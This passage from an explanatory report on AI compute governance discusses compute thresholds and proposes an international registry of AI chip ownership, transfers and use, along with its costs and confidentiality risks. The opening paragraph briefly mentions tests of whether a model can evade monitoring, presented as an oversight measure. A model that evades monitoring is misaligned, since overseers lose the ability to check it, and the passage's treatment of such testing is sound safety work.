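A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan prefers capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one. These measures address the danger more directly than a count of operations does. But someone has to run the tests, and a regulator still needs an inexpensive way to decide which developers to test. Computing power remains useful for that, especially alongside revenue.

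### What a register would record

Much of the uncertainty about who has AI chips would disappear if owners had to report their capacity. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers record each transfer, so that auditors could trace a missing chip to its last known holder. A fuller register would also cover what happens after delivery:

| Entry | Uncertainty it would reduce |
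|---|---|
| Owner, parent company and outside investors | Who controls sites such as Colossus 2 |
| Number and model of chips | Estimates based on revenue and guessed prices |
| Site and date of first use | Whether 12 or 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 |
| Power and network links | Whether a site can work as one machine |
| Largest users and their shares | Google DeepMind's range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e |

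Network links are likely to matter more over time. Pilz and colleagues expect that power shortages may lead companies to spread a training run over several sites, in which case no single site would show the run's full size.

Parts of such a register have existed or are being set up. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total power of large clusters. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits, just above the capacity of El Capitan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The new export rule requires monthly reports that list the parties to each transaction, their parent companies, the product, the quantity and the destination, but only for American-owned projects in five countries. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use.

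Cost is the weaker objection, because owners need most of this information for their own accounts, insurance and billing, and CoreWeave already publishes some of it. Tracing individual chips would cost more. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving each chip a hard-to-fake identifier, perhaps based on tiny physical differences between chips, but say nobody has worked out how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. Smuggled chips would be missing from the owners' reports, although gaps in the record of transfers might show where they had left the legal supply chain.

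Keeping the register confidential is a more serious problem. A spy who obtained a complete register would learn how much capacity each developer has and when it is about to get more. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a collection would be a uniquely attractive target, and that staff who move from the regulator to a company could take valuable knowledge with them. They also worry that an oppressive government could misuse the register.

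The risk varies by entry. Satellite images already show where the largest sites are and roughly how much power they use, so reporting those facts would reveal little new. Contracts, future deliveries and the division of chips among users are much more sensitive. A regulator could keep these confidential and publish only national totals and broad shares, after a delay of some months. That would still give outside researchers a far better check on their estimates than they have now.
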